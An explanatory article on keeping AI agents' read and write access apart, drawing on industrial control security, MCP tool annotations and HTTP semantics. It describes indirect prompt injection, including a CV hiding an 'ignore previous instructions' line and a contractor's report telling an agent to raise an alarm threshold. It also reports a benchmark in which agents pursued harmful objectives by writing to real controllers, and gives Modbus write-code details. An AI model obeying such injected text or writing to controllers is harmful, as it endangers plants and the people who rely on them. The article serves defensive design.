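# Separating Read and Write Access for AI Agents

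## Background: agent tools, least privilege and industrial control

Read access is permission to obtain information from a system without changing its state. Write access is permission to change that state, for example by moving a valve at a waterworks. Industrial plants grant read access much more widely than write access. A water utility can let hundreds of people see its tank levels but only three of them move a valve. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results in a loop, and those tools may reach databases, mailboxes, source code or machinery. Can an organisation let an agent see the tank levels and be sure that it cannot move the valve?

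An agent's effective access is everything it can read or change, either directly or through other tools, programs, agents or people. This may be much wider than the agent's own list of permissions.

Suppose a water utility has an AI maintenance assistant that answers engineers' questions about pumps. It has tools to query past sensor readings, search repair records and open work orders, but none to command equipment.

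### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The program that runs the agent first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which responds with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the response is a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

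The model only produces text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses files or databases directly. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while its closing message mostly signals that the work is finished. A reviewer who reads only the closing messages will miss most of what such an agent did.

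Suppose an engineer asks the hypothetical assistant why pump 4 stopped overnight. The first tool call fetches the pump's readings from midnight to six, which show the motor getting hotter. The second searches the motor's repair records and returns a contractor's report. The assistant then writes its answer. The model generated the second call only after receiving the temperatures from the first, and no programmer had specified the sequence in advance.

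### The Model Context Protocol

The common open standard for connecting tools to agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), under which programs called servers offer the tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). When the MCP project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

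Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a system of hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The server provides tools for accessing a resource, such as a database.

The client and server rely mainly on two kinds of message. In the first, the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, sometimes with annotations about its behaviour. In the second, the client sends a tool's name and a set of arguments, and the server returns a result. A call that reads a tank level therefore has the same format as one that opens a valve.

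Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. It does require servers to validate their inputs and implement access controls. A server may also limit its list of tools to those the caller's credentials permit. Each request includes credentials, so the server can check them every time.

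The full conversation stays with the host, and by design a server cannot read all of it or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy. It also means that a server in front of the utility's readings can check which account made a call and with what arguments, but not whether an engineer's question or a sentence in a contractor's report led to it. The host does not necessarily make up for this. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

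### Prompt injection

The contractor's report matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads some material and follows text in it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate has no access to the system, but writes a document that it will read. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

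It is possible because the agent loop delivers everything to the model as one run of text, including the operator's rules, the engineer's question, the tool descriptions and the contractor's report. Programs do label the parts. The interface that Codex uses gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry, with the system ranked first, then the developer, then the user. But these labels are also input, and a model trained to respect them can still fail to do so.

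Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. The solution was parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database in a way that prevents it from interpreting them as a command. David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and no step in that process separates instructions from data.

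*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a version of this claim for models that turn all their input into one shared internal representation and have no enforced separation between control and data. Such a model cannot reliably recover which source a passage came from, and untrusted passages enter the computation that determines what it does next. Training is finite, so it cannot cover the endless ways of rephrasing an attack. Perfect prevention is therefore impossible for these models. The result does not rule out defences that make attacks rarer, or future designs that build the separation in.

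An agent must act on some of what it reads to be useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a tool's documentation is outside text that an agent has to follow in order to use the tool. An agent summarising one software issue may also find that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to summarise both. They distinguish this welcome flexibility from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's source.

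David C concludes that designers should plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Suppose the report on pump 4 contains an instruction to raise the motor's temperature alarm threshold. The harm this could do depends on what the hypothetical assistant's tools, and the systems behind them, can change.

### Least privilege

The usual precaution is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from honest errors as well as from intruders. If a reporting program has no permission to delete records, neither a bug nor an attacker who takes it over can make it delete them. The same paper's glossary uses the distinction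 between reading and writing to illustrate what a permission is.

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job is. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with apps on an Android phone. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can read the list on installation, and an analyst can check the code to see whether each permission is necessary. An agent has no such fixed code to check. It receives its task in ordinary language, and the next task may be quite different.

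Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, to say that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. Nobody could write that policy before knowing the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access. The system could wipe the agent's context, meaning the text accumulated so far, and work out new permissions, which is secure but loses useful information. If it keeps the context, it has to work out the new permissions while text from strangers is already in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

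In practice, developers tend to grant agents a broad set of tools in advance to cover whatever comes up. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite work showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host machines. They also cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take actions. These findings do not establish the developers' motives, but a plausible reason is that users see an agent fail when it lacks a tool, while nobody notices a surplus permission until something misuses it.

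### The parts of a plant

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value that the process should hold, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or a motor. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer built for this work. At the invented utility, a sensor reports the water level in a tank, and a PLC compares it with the set point and starts or stops a pump, without anyone needing to watch.

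A utility has many such sites spread over a wide area, and operators oversee them through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. A server in the control centre polls the controllers at regular intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples, and can send them new set points. Operators work at screens that NIST calls human-machine interfaces. These screens can provide both read and write access, so an operator can check a tank's level and change its set point on the same display. A database called the historian stores past readings. Managers also want to know how the plant is running, but they work on the business network, which is outside the control systems and carries email, accounts and planning software.

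Some OT systems only monitor. According to NIST, the sensors in a typical monitoring system have no direct connection to any actuator. Their readings go to a station where a person analyses them. For example, if a sensor reports that a server room is hot, someone in the control centre switches on an extra air conditioner. NIST still counts this as OT, with a human in the loop, because the readings are meant to prompt someone to act.

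### Levels, zones and conduits

The Purdue model arranges this equipment in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, say the model is still widely accepted and describe its levels roughly as follows.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | At the invented utility |
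|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump, valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that runs the pump |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems and operator screens | The control-room displays |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and systems that manage operations | The database of past readings |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate IT | Email, repair records, work orders |

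The levels are useful for security because network engineers can base firewall rules on them. NIST advises plants to allow connections only between adjacent levels, so a device at level 4 should not communicate directly with anything at level 2, 1 or 0. Plants often add a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the business side and the control side, so that traffic from either side stops there first.

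ISA/IEC 62443, a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a network into zones with different security requirements and joins them by controlled connections called conduits. According to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026), a conduit is typically a firewall or a one-way gateway, which lets data pass in only one direction.

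Zones need not match levels. For example, Sain and colleagues use a test plant that simulates a factory moulding plastic parts and has four zones, for the enterprise, the DMZ, the shop floor and legacy equipment. The shop-floor controllers use a modern protocol with built-in security. The legacy zone holds a device that imitates an old temperature controller and uses Modbus, a widespread protocol that in its common form has no security features. The Purdue model classes all of these as local controllers, but the old one is much easier to attack, so it sits behind its own firewall.

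CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models are typically used at the top levels, 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network, while predictive models trained on sensor data are more common at levels 0 to 3. The invented maintenance assistant is in the first group. It runs on the business network, alongside the repair records and the work-order system, and reads a copy of the historian's data. NIST's firewall advice rules out a direct connection from that network to the PLC that runs pump 4.

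## How industrial plants enforce the split, and how it has failed there

A firewall rule that stops the office network from reaching a pump's controller is set in software, so anyone who can edit the rule can remove it. Plants therefore combine firewalls with other mechanisms, some of them physical. Each blocks a particular kind of change and leaves others possible, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it for an AI agent.

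### One-way gateways

The NIST *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) presents the one-way gateway as an alternative to a firewall. A firewall can pass traffic in both directions and applies rules to decide what gets through. In a one-way gateway, the hardware fixes the direction, as ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* explains. A common design joins two machines with a single optical fibre that has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end.

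Suppose the invented utility uses such a gateway to copy its historian to the office network. The copying takes four steps:

1. A program on the plant side logs in to the historian as an ordinary user and fetches the newest readings.
2. It packs them into numbered messages and sends them down the fibre. Most network software waits for the receiver to acknowledge each message, which is impossible here, so the program sends without waiting and adds spare data from which the receiver can repair small errors.
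3. A program on the office side checks the numbers for gaps and writes the readings into a second database, the replica.
4. Engineers and the maintenance assistant query the replica.

The assistant's queries therefore reach only the replica. If a sentence in a contractor's report led the assistant to send a pump command, the gateway could not carry it, even if an attacker controlled every computer in the office. However, nobody in the office can request a reading that the plant side does not already send, or ask for a lost message again. The replica can also go stale without any visible error. The assistant would then report yesterday's tank level as today's, so a reviewer should check that every answer includes the time of the reading.

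Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which sells these devices, describes a nuclear plant that used them to copy historian and Modbus data to business users while removing all inbound access to its control networks. This arrangement is normal in the nuclear industry. According to *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, from the US industry's trade association, NEI, critical systems at nuclear plants either have no network connection or are isolated from office computers by a hardware device. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summarises the federal rule, 10 CFR 73.54, as requiring operators to protect safety, security and emergency systems from attacks that would alter data or software, deny access to systems, or disrupt their operation.

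A gateway protects only the equipment behind it, and only from attacks that would have to pass through it. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a gateway between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, which may protect the field devices, controllers and operator screens from an attack that begins at a higher level. It cannot stop an attack that arrives through a technician's laptop, a USB stick or a modem that a pump manufacturer installed for remote support. A reviewer therefore needs a list of every connection into the plant, including temporary ones, as well as the gateway's specification.

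### Filtering commands

Some links have to carry traffic both ways. A historian, for example, must request readings from a controller. On such a link, a firewall can inspect the industrial protocol itself. Modbus makes this fairly easy because each request contains a function code, a number that identifies the operation.

| Modbus function code | Operation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Read on/off values | Read |
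| 3 and 4 | Read numerical registers | Read |
| 5 and 6 | Set one on/off value or one register | Write |
| 15 and 16 | Set several values or registers | Write |
| 23 | Set some registers and read others in one request | Both |

At the invented utility, the firewall in front of pump 4's PLC could accept connections only from the historian and pass only requests with function codes 1 to 4. The PLC cannot do this itself, because ordinary Modbus requests have no field for a password or a user's identity, so it treats a stranger's command like one from the control room. The Modbus Organisation added a secure variant in 2018, but Sain and colleagues report that few plants have adopted it, which they attribute to the long service life of industrial equipment.

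The rule should list the codes it permits, because a firewall that blocked only codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 would let through code 23, which also writes. Some manufacturers also assign their own functions to spare codes. Schneider Electric, for instance, uses code 90 for a private protocol that includes programming the controller. ISA/IEC 62443 accordingly calls for boundaries between zones to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception.

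A function code does not indicate what a write will do. Setting one register might change the language on a display, and setting the next might double a pump's speed. Only the plant's engineers have the register map, and a filter that permits some writes needs rules based on it, with a range of acceptable values for each register. Too many reads can also cause trouble. Stouffer and colleagues point out that many OT devices have little spare computing capacity, so an agent that queried an old controller hundreds of times in a loop might slow it down. Querying a replica avoids this.

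MCP has nothing like the table of function codes. Whoever writes an MCP server names each tool and decides what it does, so a tool called "get_status" could also reset a counter. A firewall for MCP can allow or block tools by name, but first someone has to find out what each tool changes.

### Key switches

Many PLCs and safety controllers have a key switch on the front. Its positions are typically called "Run", "Program" and "Remote", though the names vary between manufacturers. In Program, an engineer's workstation can load new control logic into the device. In Run, the controller executes the logic it already has and rejects attempts to replace it. Remote lets software on the workstation choose between the two modes. Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to leave the key in Run except while someone is programming the device. A remote attacker then can't replace the logic unless someone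 at the device turns the key.

How much protection the key gives depends on how it is wired. On some devices the controller's own software reads the switch position and accepts or rejects new logic accordingly, so a flaw in that software could defeat the key. US regulators want a stronger barrier for reactor safety systems. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007), interim guidance for the staff who review digital designs, covers workstations that can alter a safety system. It states that the key switch must either physically open the data circuit or block the signal with hardwired logic, and that disconnection by software does not qualify. One example of hardwired logic is an electronic AND gate that passes the workstation's data only while the switch holds the gate's other input at "true". The workstation must also be physically unable to change more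 than one of the safety system's redundant divisions at a time.

Run mode generally protects the program but not the values it uses. Operators have to adjust set points while a pump is working, so many controllers in Run still accept new set points over the network. If every key is in Run, nobody can easily replace the control logic, but the controllers may still not be read-only.

### Select-before-operate

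Electricity companies often require two messages before a remote device acts, a procedure called select-before-operate. Two of the industry's main protocols, DNP3 and IEC 61850, support it. To open a circuit breaker, the control centre first sends a "select" message that names the breaker and the action. The device at the substation checks that the request is valid, arms that breaker, starts a timer and returns a confirmation. The control centre compares the confirmation with its request and sends an "operate" message with the same details. The device opens the breaker only if the second message matches the first and arrives before the timer runs out, and otherwise disarms it.

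This catches corrupted messages and commands addressed to the wrong breaker. It does not show that anyone authorised the action, because the same console sends both messages, and its software may send both after a single click.

A developer could copy the procedure for an agent by splitting a dangerous tool into an "arm" call and an "execute" call. That would catch a malformed argument or a command to the wrong pump if something compares the two calls. It would not catch an injected instruction, since a model that has followed it once will probably make the second call too. The second step amounts to approval only if it comes from a person or program that the injected text could not have influenced.

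### Independent safety systems

A plant also needs protection from commands that are valid and authorised but wrong. Stouffer and colleagues describe the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. A very simple version at the invented utility could be a float switch near the top of the tank that cuts power to the pump. It would work even if the PLC had failed or received an absurd set point.

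Engineers traditionally kept safety systems entirely separate from control systems. Some modern products combine the two, which lets the safety system report its status to the control system but also creates a connection between them. Under ISA/IEC 62443, plants should put safety equipment in separate zones from other equipment or treat the whole combined zone as safety-related.

The NRC guidance allows two-way communication between safety equipment and other systems under strict conditions. A safety channel must not depend on anything outside its own division to perform its safety function, and no outside signal may prevent or delay that function. The protection must be inside the division that needs it and must keep working whatever errors or malfunctions occur in the equipment sending the messages. For agents, this would mean that the system receiving a command enforces the limit, and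 that the limit holds however badly the agent behaves.

Safety systems cover only the hazards that engineers anticipated. The float switch prevents an overflow but would not react if the tank drained all night.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It spread partly through USB sticks, so it did not need an internet connection to the plant. While it interfered with the process, it replayed recordings of normal readings, so the plant appeared to operators to be running well. A plant can detect such tampering only with a measurement that does not pass through the compromised controller, such as one from a separate vibration sensor or a technician with a gauge. The equivalent for an AI agent is a record of its actions that comes from the systems it touched and is stored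 where the agent cannot edit it.

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 cut power to roughly 225,000 customers of three distribution companies for several hours. The attackers used stolen staff passwords and remote access to reach the operators' consoles, where they opened circuit breakers while some operators watched the cursor move. A protocol filter would not have stopped them, because the consoles had permission to send these commands, and select-before-operate would have confirmed each one. The companies restored power largely by sending crews to close the breakers by hand. The weak point was a remote connection that let outsiders use a console with full write access. An agent that controls a browser or desktop where an operator is already logged in can likewise do whatever the operator can do there, regardless of its own list of tools.

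In 2017, the Triton attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through an engineering workstation. The controllers had key switches, but someone had left the key in the Program position, so the attackers could load their own code. The plant found out when some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Leaving the key in Run would have hindered the attackers, but leaving it in Program caused no problems that would have prompted anyone to turn it back. Plants can set an alarm that sounds whenever a key leaves Run. Temporary write permissions for agents need a similar alarm or an automatic expiry, because an agent with too much access still works normally, so nobody is prompted to revoke it.

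### Agents and writable controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what language-model agents could do where nothing separated reading from writing. The researchers gave agents built on five models a harmful objective and a network connection to one of four commercial controllers. The controllers were real, but the physical process was simulated on an isolated network. The controllers were in Run mode, but the researchers had deliberately left their values writable.

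The agent obtained a valid reading from the controller in 142 of the 240 episodes, and in 141 of those it then made a write that the controller accepted. These controllers had no barriers, so the ratio is not an estimate for working plants. It does show that once an agent has worked out how to communicate with such a controller, writing to it is little different from reading it. Until a reviewer has seen the filter or gateway that stops commands, it is safest to assume that any network route for reading a controller can also be used to write to it.

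Accepted writes often failed to sustain the harmful condition. Agents succeeded in only 75 of the 240 episodes, partly because the control logic counteracted their changes.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 90 matched pairs of episodes with the same controllers, tasks and models, giving the agent a more detailed view of the process in one episode of each pair. Among episodes in which the agent had written to a relevant value, success rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) with the basic view to 64.0% (57 of 89) with the detailed one. They conclude that operators should keep detailed monitoring data separate from permission to write. They did not test this or any other defence, but the result is a reason to be careful about giving one agent both. A utility could give its maintenance assistant very detailed readings with little risk to the pumps as long as the assistant has no way to write to the controllers.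 If it could write to them, the same readings would make it more effective when misdirected.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

The joint guidance that describes the Purdue levels, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), comes from nine agencies in seven countries and is voluntary. It covers AI agents as well as older predictive models, and much of its advice applies the mechanisms above to them.

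CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access to the control network. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that keeps an audit record. The aim is to stop the AI system from becoming a permanent attack path into the plant. Temporary connections are still possible, but the agencies want plants to approve them and route them through their existing buffer network.

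The agencies' worked example is a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. People monitor it using a statistical check for unusual predictions, a performance dashboard, and a timestamped log of every input and output. The agencies want logs to identify the AI system separately from any human user or ordinary machine account. At the invented utility, this would let an investigator tell whether the assistant or an engineer had opened a work order.

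For passive systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest passing the recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more wary of AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, since a model can produce plausible but false information.

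The guidance only loosely defines the human's role. A person who approves whatever the AI system recommends would formally be in the loop, and the agencies warn that staff may come to rely too heavily on automation.

### How vendors connect agents to control systems

SCADA vendors have begun to build MCP into their products. Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the Ignition SCADA platform, announced an MCP module in September 2025 that it said would give AI systems access to live plant values, databases, configuration and design tools. The early version that followed in 2026 was much more limited. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, it contains no tools of its own. Users write a script for each tool, describe it so a model can decide when to call it, and list the tools each server should offer. A server checks the caller's key and security level.

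Under this arrangement, whether an agent has read or write access depends on what an engineer wrote in a script. The company's sample configuration makes every tool in a project available to any authenticated caller. The company recommends this only for testing and warns that it could clutter the model's context with unneeded tools. It could also extend an agent's permissions by accident. If someone later adds to the project a script that changes a set point, the agent gains that tool without anyone editing its configuration. A reviewer should look for the asterisk that means "all tools" and ask for an explicit list instead.

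In the company's survey of people who downloaded the module, about 80% planned to use agents to develop projects, for instance by writing scripts and building operator screens. Somewhat fewer planned to use them for data analysis or live troubleshooting. An agent that writes a SCADA system's scripts and screens has a powerful kind of write access, even if it never sends a command to a pump, because operators will later see the plant and act on it through whatever the agent built.

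Other vendors are starting to do the same. The industrial software company PTC has previewed MCP in its ThingWorx platform, and Khokhar, a product manager there, describes it as a way for agents to connect and retrieve data.

Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, an independent server for Ignition, comes with 17 ready-made tools. Most read project files, and two read current and past values if the user supplies the address of a live system. The other two write values and run scripts, and both are off unless someone starts the server with a particular option. Nodeblue warns that these two can move real equipment and advises against enabling them on production systems without fully understanding what the agent can touch.

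Writes are off by default, which is good practice, and an agent cannot turn them on itself because the server accepts no tool call that does so. But a single option turns on both tools, so an engineer who wants the agent to adjust one value also lets it run any script on the SCADA server. Nodeblue itself calls these writes unaudited, in a comparison that promotes its paid product.

A reviewer should also check what the MCP server's account allows when it is used without going through the server. Nodeblue's example connects with an account called "admin", and its setup instructions list web addresses on the SCADA system for writing values and running scripts, as well as for reading. If an engineer follows the instructions in full, the write route exists even when the option is off, and another program with the same password may be able to use it.

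Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, go further and let agents run the machines. Their simulated factory assembles wooden blocks on plates, using six modules around a conveyor belt. Each module has an MCP server that offers its functions, such as inserting a block or inspecting a plate, as tools and calls them through OPC UA, a widely used industrial protocol. The researchers compared a single agent, a group of agents that passed work to one another, and a group under a central coordinator. Over nine tasks with ten runs each, the single agent and the group without a coordinator both succeeded in an average of 93% of runs. The coordinated group did best when a section of conveyor reported success without moving anything. It rerouted plates around the fault in all ten runs, although nobody had programmed a response to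 it.

In the system Köhle and colleagues describe, a separate program checks the factory's state before each call to the model and removes the tools that cannot physically be used at that moment. The agent cannot inspect a plate, for example, until the inspection module has loaded one. This resembles a plant interlock, a rule that blocks an action until its preconditions hold, but it only hides operations that the underlying controllers would reject anyway. It prevents wasted attempts but does not stop a command that is possible but unwanted, such as sending a good product to be recycled.

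### What the industrial split depends on

Plants can separate reading from writing because several things are true of their equipment, and some of these are not true of agents.

1. *The commands are few and known.* An engineer can list every function code and register that a pump controller accepts. Stouffer and colleagues observe that OT traffic is also more repeatable than office traffic, so monitoring software can record the normal pattern and flag an unfamiliar command. An agent's calls vary with every question, and a tool that runs scripts has no finite list of commands at all.

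2. *The effects are predictable.* Engineers know roughly what a higher set point will do to a tank, and they can test a change before making it. The effect of an email or an edited document depends on who reads it and which other programs process it.

3. *The equipment does not obey data as instructions.* The NRC guidance requires safety systems to use only predefined sets of data, with each item in the same place in every message. No incoming message may make the processor jump to a different part of its program. A reading of 90 degrees can trip an alarm because the program already contains a rule for it, but it cannot add a rule. A contractor's report can in effect give the maintenance assistant a new one.

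4. *The channels are separate.* Readings leave through a gateway that cannot carry commands back, or a filter distinguishes the two by function code. In an agent, instructions and data share one prompt, and a single account often serves for both reading and writing.

5. *An independent safety layer remains.* If the gateway, the filter and the operator all fail, the float switch still stops the pump. Software has a few partial equivalents, such as a bank's limit on payments or a backup that the agent's account cannot delete, but many of the systems that agents use have nothing comparable unless someone adds it.

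## Sorting an agent's tools by what they change

MCP has no equivalent of Modbus function codes, so a designer has to sort an agent's tools one at a time before deciding which to allow. A tool's purpose is a poor guide, because a tool built to fetch information may also change something.

### Four questions for each tool

1. *Does it change stored state?* This includes records, files and settings.
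2. *Does it move equipment or money?*
3. *Does it send anything outside the organisation?* An email does, and so does a request to a website, since the web address can itself contain data.
4. *Does it leave text that another program or person will act on?* Examples are a work order, a note in a shared folder and a line in a file that another program reads every night.

If any answer is yes, the designer should treat the tool as write access unless someone can give a good reason not to. The questions overlap on purpose. A work order is a row in a database, so the answer to the first question is already yes, but the fourth is a reminder that a technician may close a valve because of that row.

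The answers should describe the most harmful call the tool would accept, using the account it actually runs under. The typical call matters much less, because an injected instruction won't resemble it.

Taken literally, the first question would cover nearly every tool, since most systems write a log entry whenever someone reads from them. A sensible limit is to ignore changes that nobody relies on, such as most log entries. Marking an email as read may still count, because an engineer who looks only at unread messages could then miss a supplier's warning.

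A reviewer can test a supposedly read-only tool by calling it on a copy of the system and comparing the stored data before and after. This can reveal undocumented side effects, but only for the arguments the reviewer tried. To check other arguments, someone has to read the tool's code, and read it again when the server is updated.

### Safe requests on the web

The web has had a rule for separating reads from writes for decades. Each request in HTTP, the web's main protocol, begins with a method, such as GET to ask for a page or POST to submit data for the server to process. GET is supposed to be "safe", which the HTTP standard, as quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, defines as "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The server may still log a GET request, because the client didn't ask for the log entry.

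Under this rule, a search engine can follow every link on a site and a browser can repeat a GET after a lost connection without asking anyone, because neither action should change anything.

However, a method only indicates what the client intends. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) explains that software along the route can see the intent of a PUT request, which is to replace a stored item, but the exact effect depends on the server. The protocol doesn't prevent a programmer from making a GET request delete a file.

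In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked them, to make browsing seem faster. Within two days, the software company 37signals warned other developers about it. According to *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, customers had reported that pages were disappearing from Backpack, 37signals' new organiser. The accelerator was following links on those pages such as "delete this". It ran alongside the customer's browser, so it could reach pages behind the login. The site had an "Are you sure?" prompt, but the prompt was a script in the page, which the accelerator ignored.

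*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported that 37signals began blocking the accelerator's requests within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Google had tried to avoid such accidents by skipping links with a question mark in the address, assuming that links that performed functions would usually have one. A Google executive conceded that this assumption might be wrong, and the president of 37signals conceded that deletions should technically use buttons, which can send a POST request, rather than links.

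Developers argued about who was to blame. Some commenters on the 37signals post said that any site that deleted things in response to a GET was broken. David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals, replied that under the standard, GET only "SHOULD NOT" have such effects. He said many developers had considered a login a good enough reason to depart from that recommendation, because logins had always kept automated visitors out. Bicking likewise argued in *Breaking the Web We Have* that "shouldn't" does not mean "can't", and that software has to handle the web as it is.

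For someone designing an agent, Bicking's view is safer to plan around. The mislabelled links caused little trouble while only people clicked them, because people can read the word "delete". The damage began when a program started acting on the label automatically. Agents are also new users of old systems, so a developer who turns an existing web interface into tools should not assume that every GET is a read. A confirmation that appears only on the screen doesn't help either, because a program that calls the system directly bypasses it.

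The opposite problem, a harmless request that looks like a change, is also common. Web addresses have practical length limits, so many sites send long searches by POST. Software without specific knowledge of the server then can't tell that the request is only a search. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method for this case, which carries a long query as POST does but is explicitly safe. As with POST, software can't tell whether an MCP tool call only reads data without specific knowledge of the server.

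### MCP's tool annotations

MCP servers can supply the missing information through annotations, optional labels that the protocol has included since March 2025. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains how they are used.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
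| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes, that repeating a call may do more damage, and that the tool reaches the outside world. This resembles the industrial practice of denying traffic unless a rule permits it. However, many servers have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even the MCP project's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project merged a correction that olaservo had proposed in January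 (*feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, 2026).

All four names end in "hint" because the server's author writes the labels and the protocol cannot check them. A malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, and an honest author could make a mistake. During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. As a compromise, each client decides how much weight to give the labels, based on the information it has about the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the project's reference page for developers, is stricter and says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

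A company can reasonably trust labels from its own servers more than labels from a server an employee found online. According to Model Context Protocol, however, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinction. A reviewer should therefore find out who wrote each label and what happens automatically because of it. If an incorrect readOnlyHint would let a tool run without approval, the label is being used as a security control, and the project advises developers to use something enforceable instead, such as network controls or a sandbox.

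Accurate annotations can still mislead. A tool that creates work orders adds a record to an internal system, so its author could correctly label it as neither destructive nor open-world. But none of the four hints would show that a technician might shut down a pump as a result. A tool that sets a pump's speed is idempotent, because setting it to 60% twice has the same effect as setting it once. This makes the call safe to repeat after a lost connection, but the first call could still do serious damage.

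Annotations also describe each tool separately. A tool that searches email is more dangerous in a session that includes a tool for sending messages, because an agent could use the two together to pass private information to an outsider. Developers have proposed more labels, for example to mark tools that handle sensitive data, and an MCP interest group is considering them.

### Tools whose effect depends on their arguments

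Some tools can't have one accurate label, because they read or write depending on what the agent asks them to do.

| Tool | A call that reads | A call that writes |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, which runs typed commands | List the files in a folder | Delete the folder |
| Web browser | Open a pump's manual | Click "approve" on a purchase |
| Free-form SQL, the language of most databases | Select a pump's repair records | Update the pump's alarm threshold |

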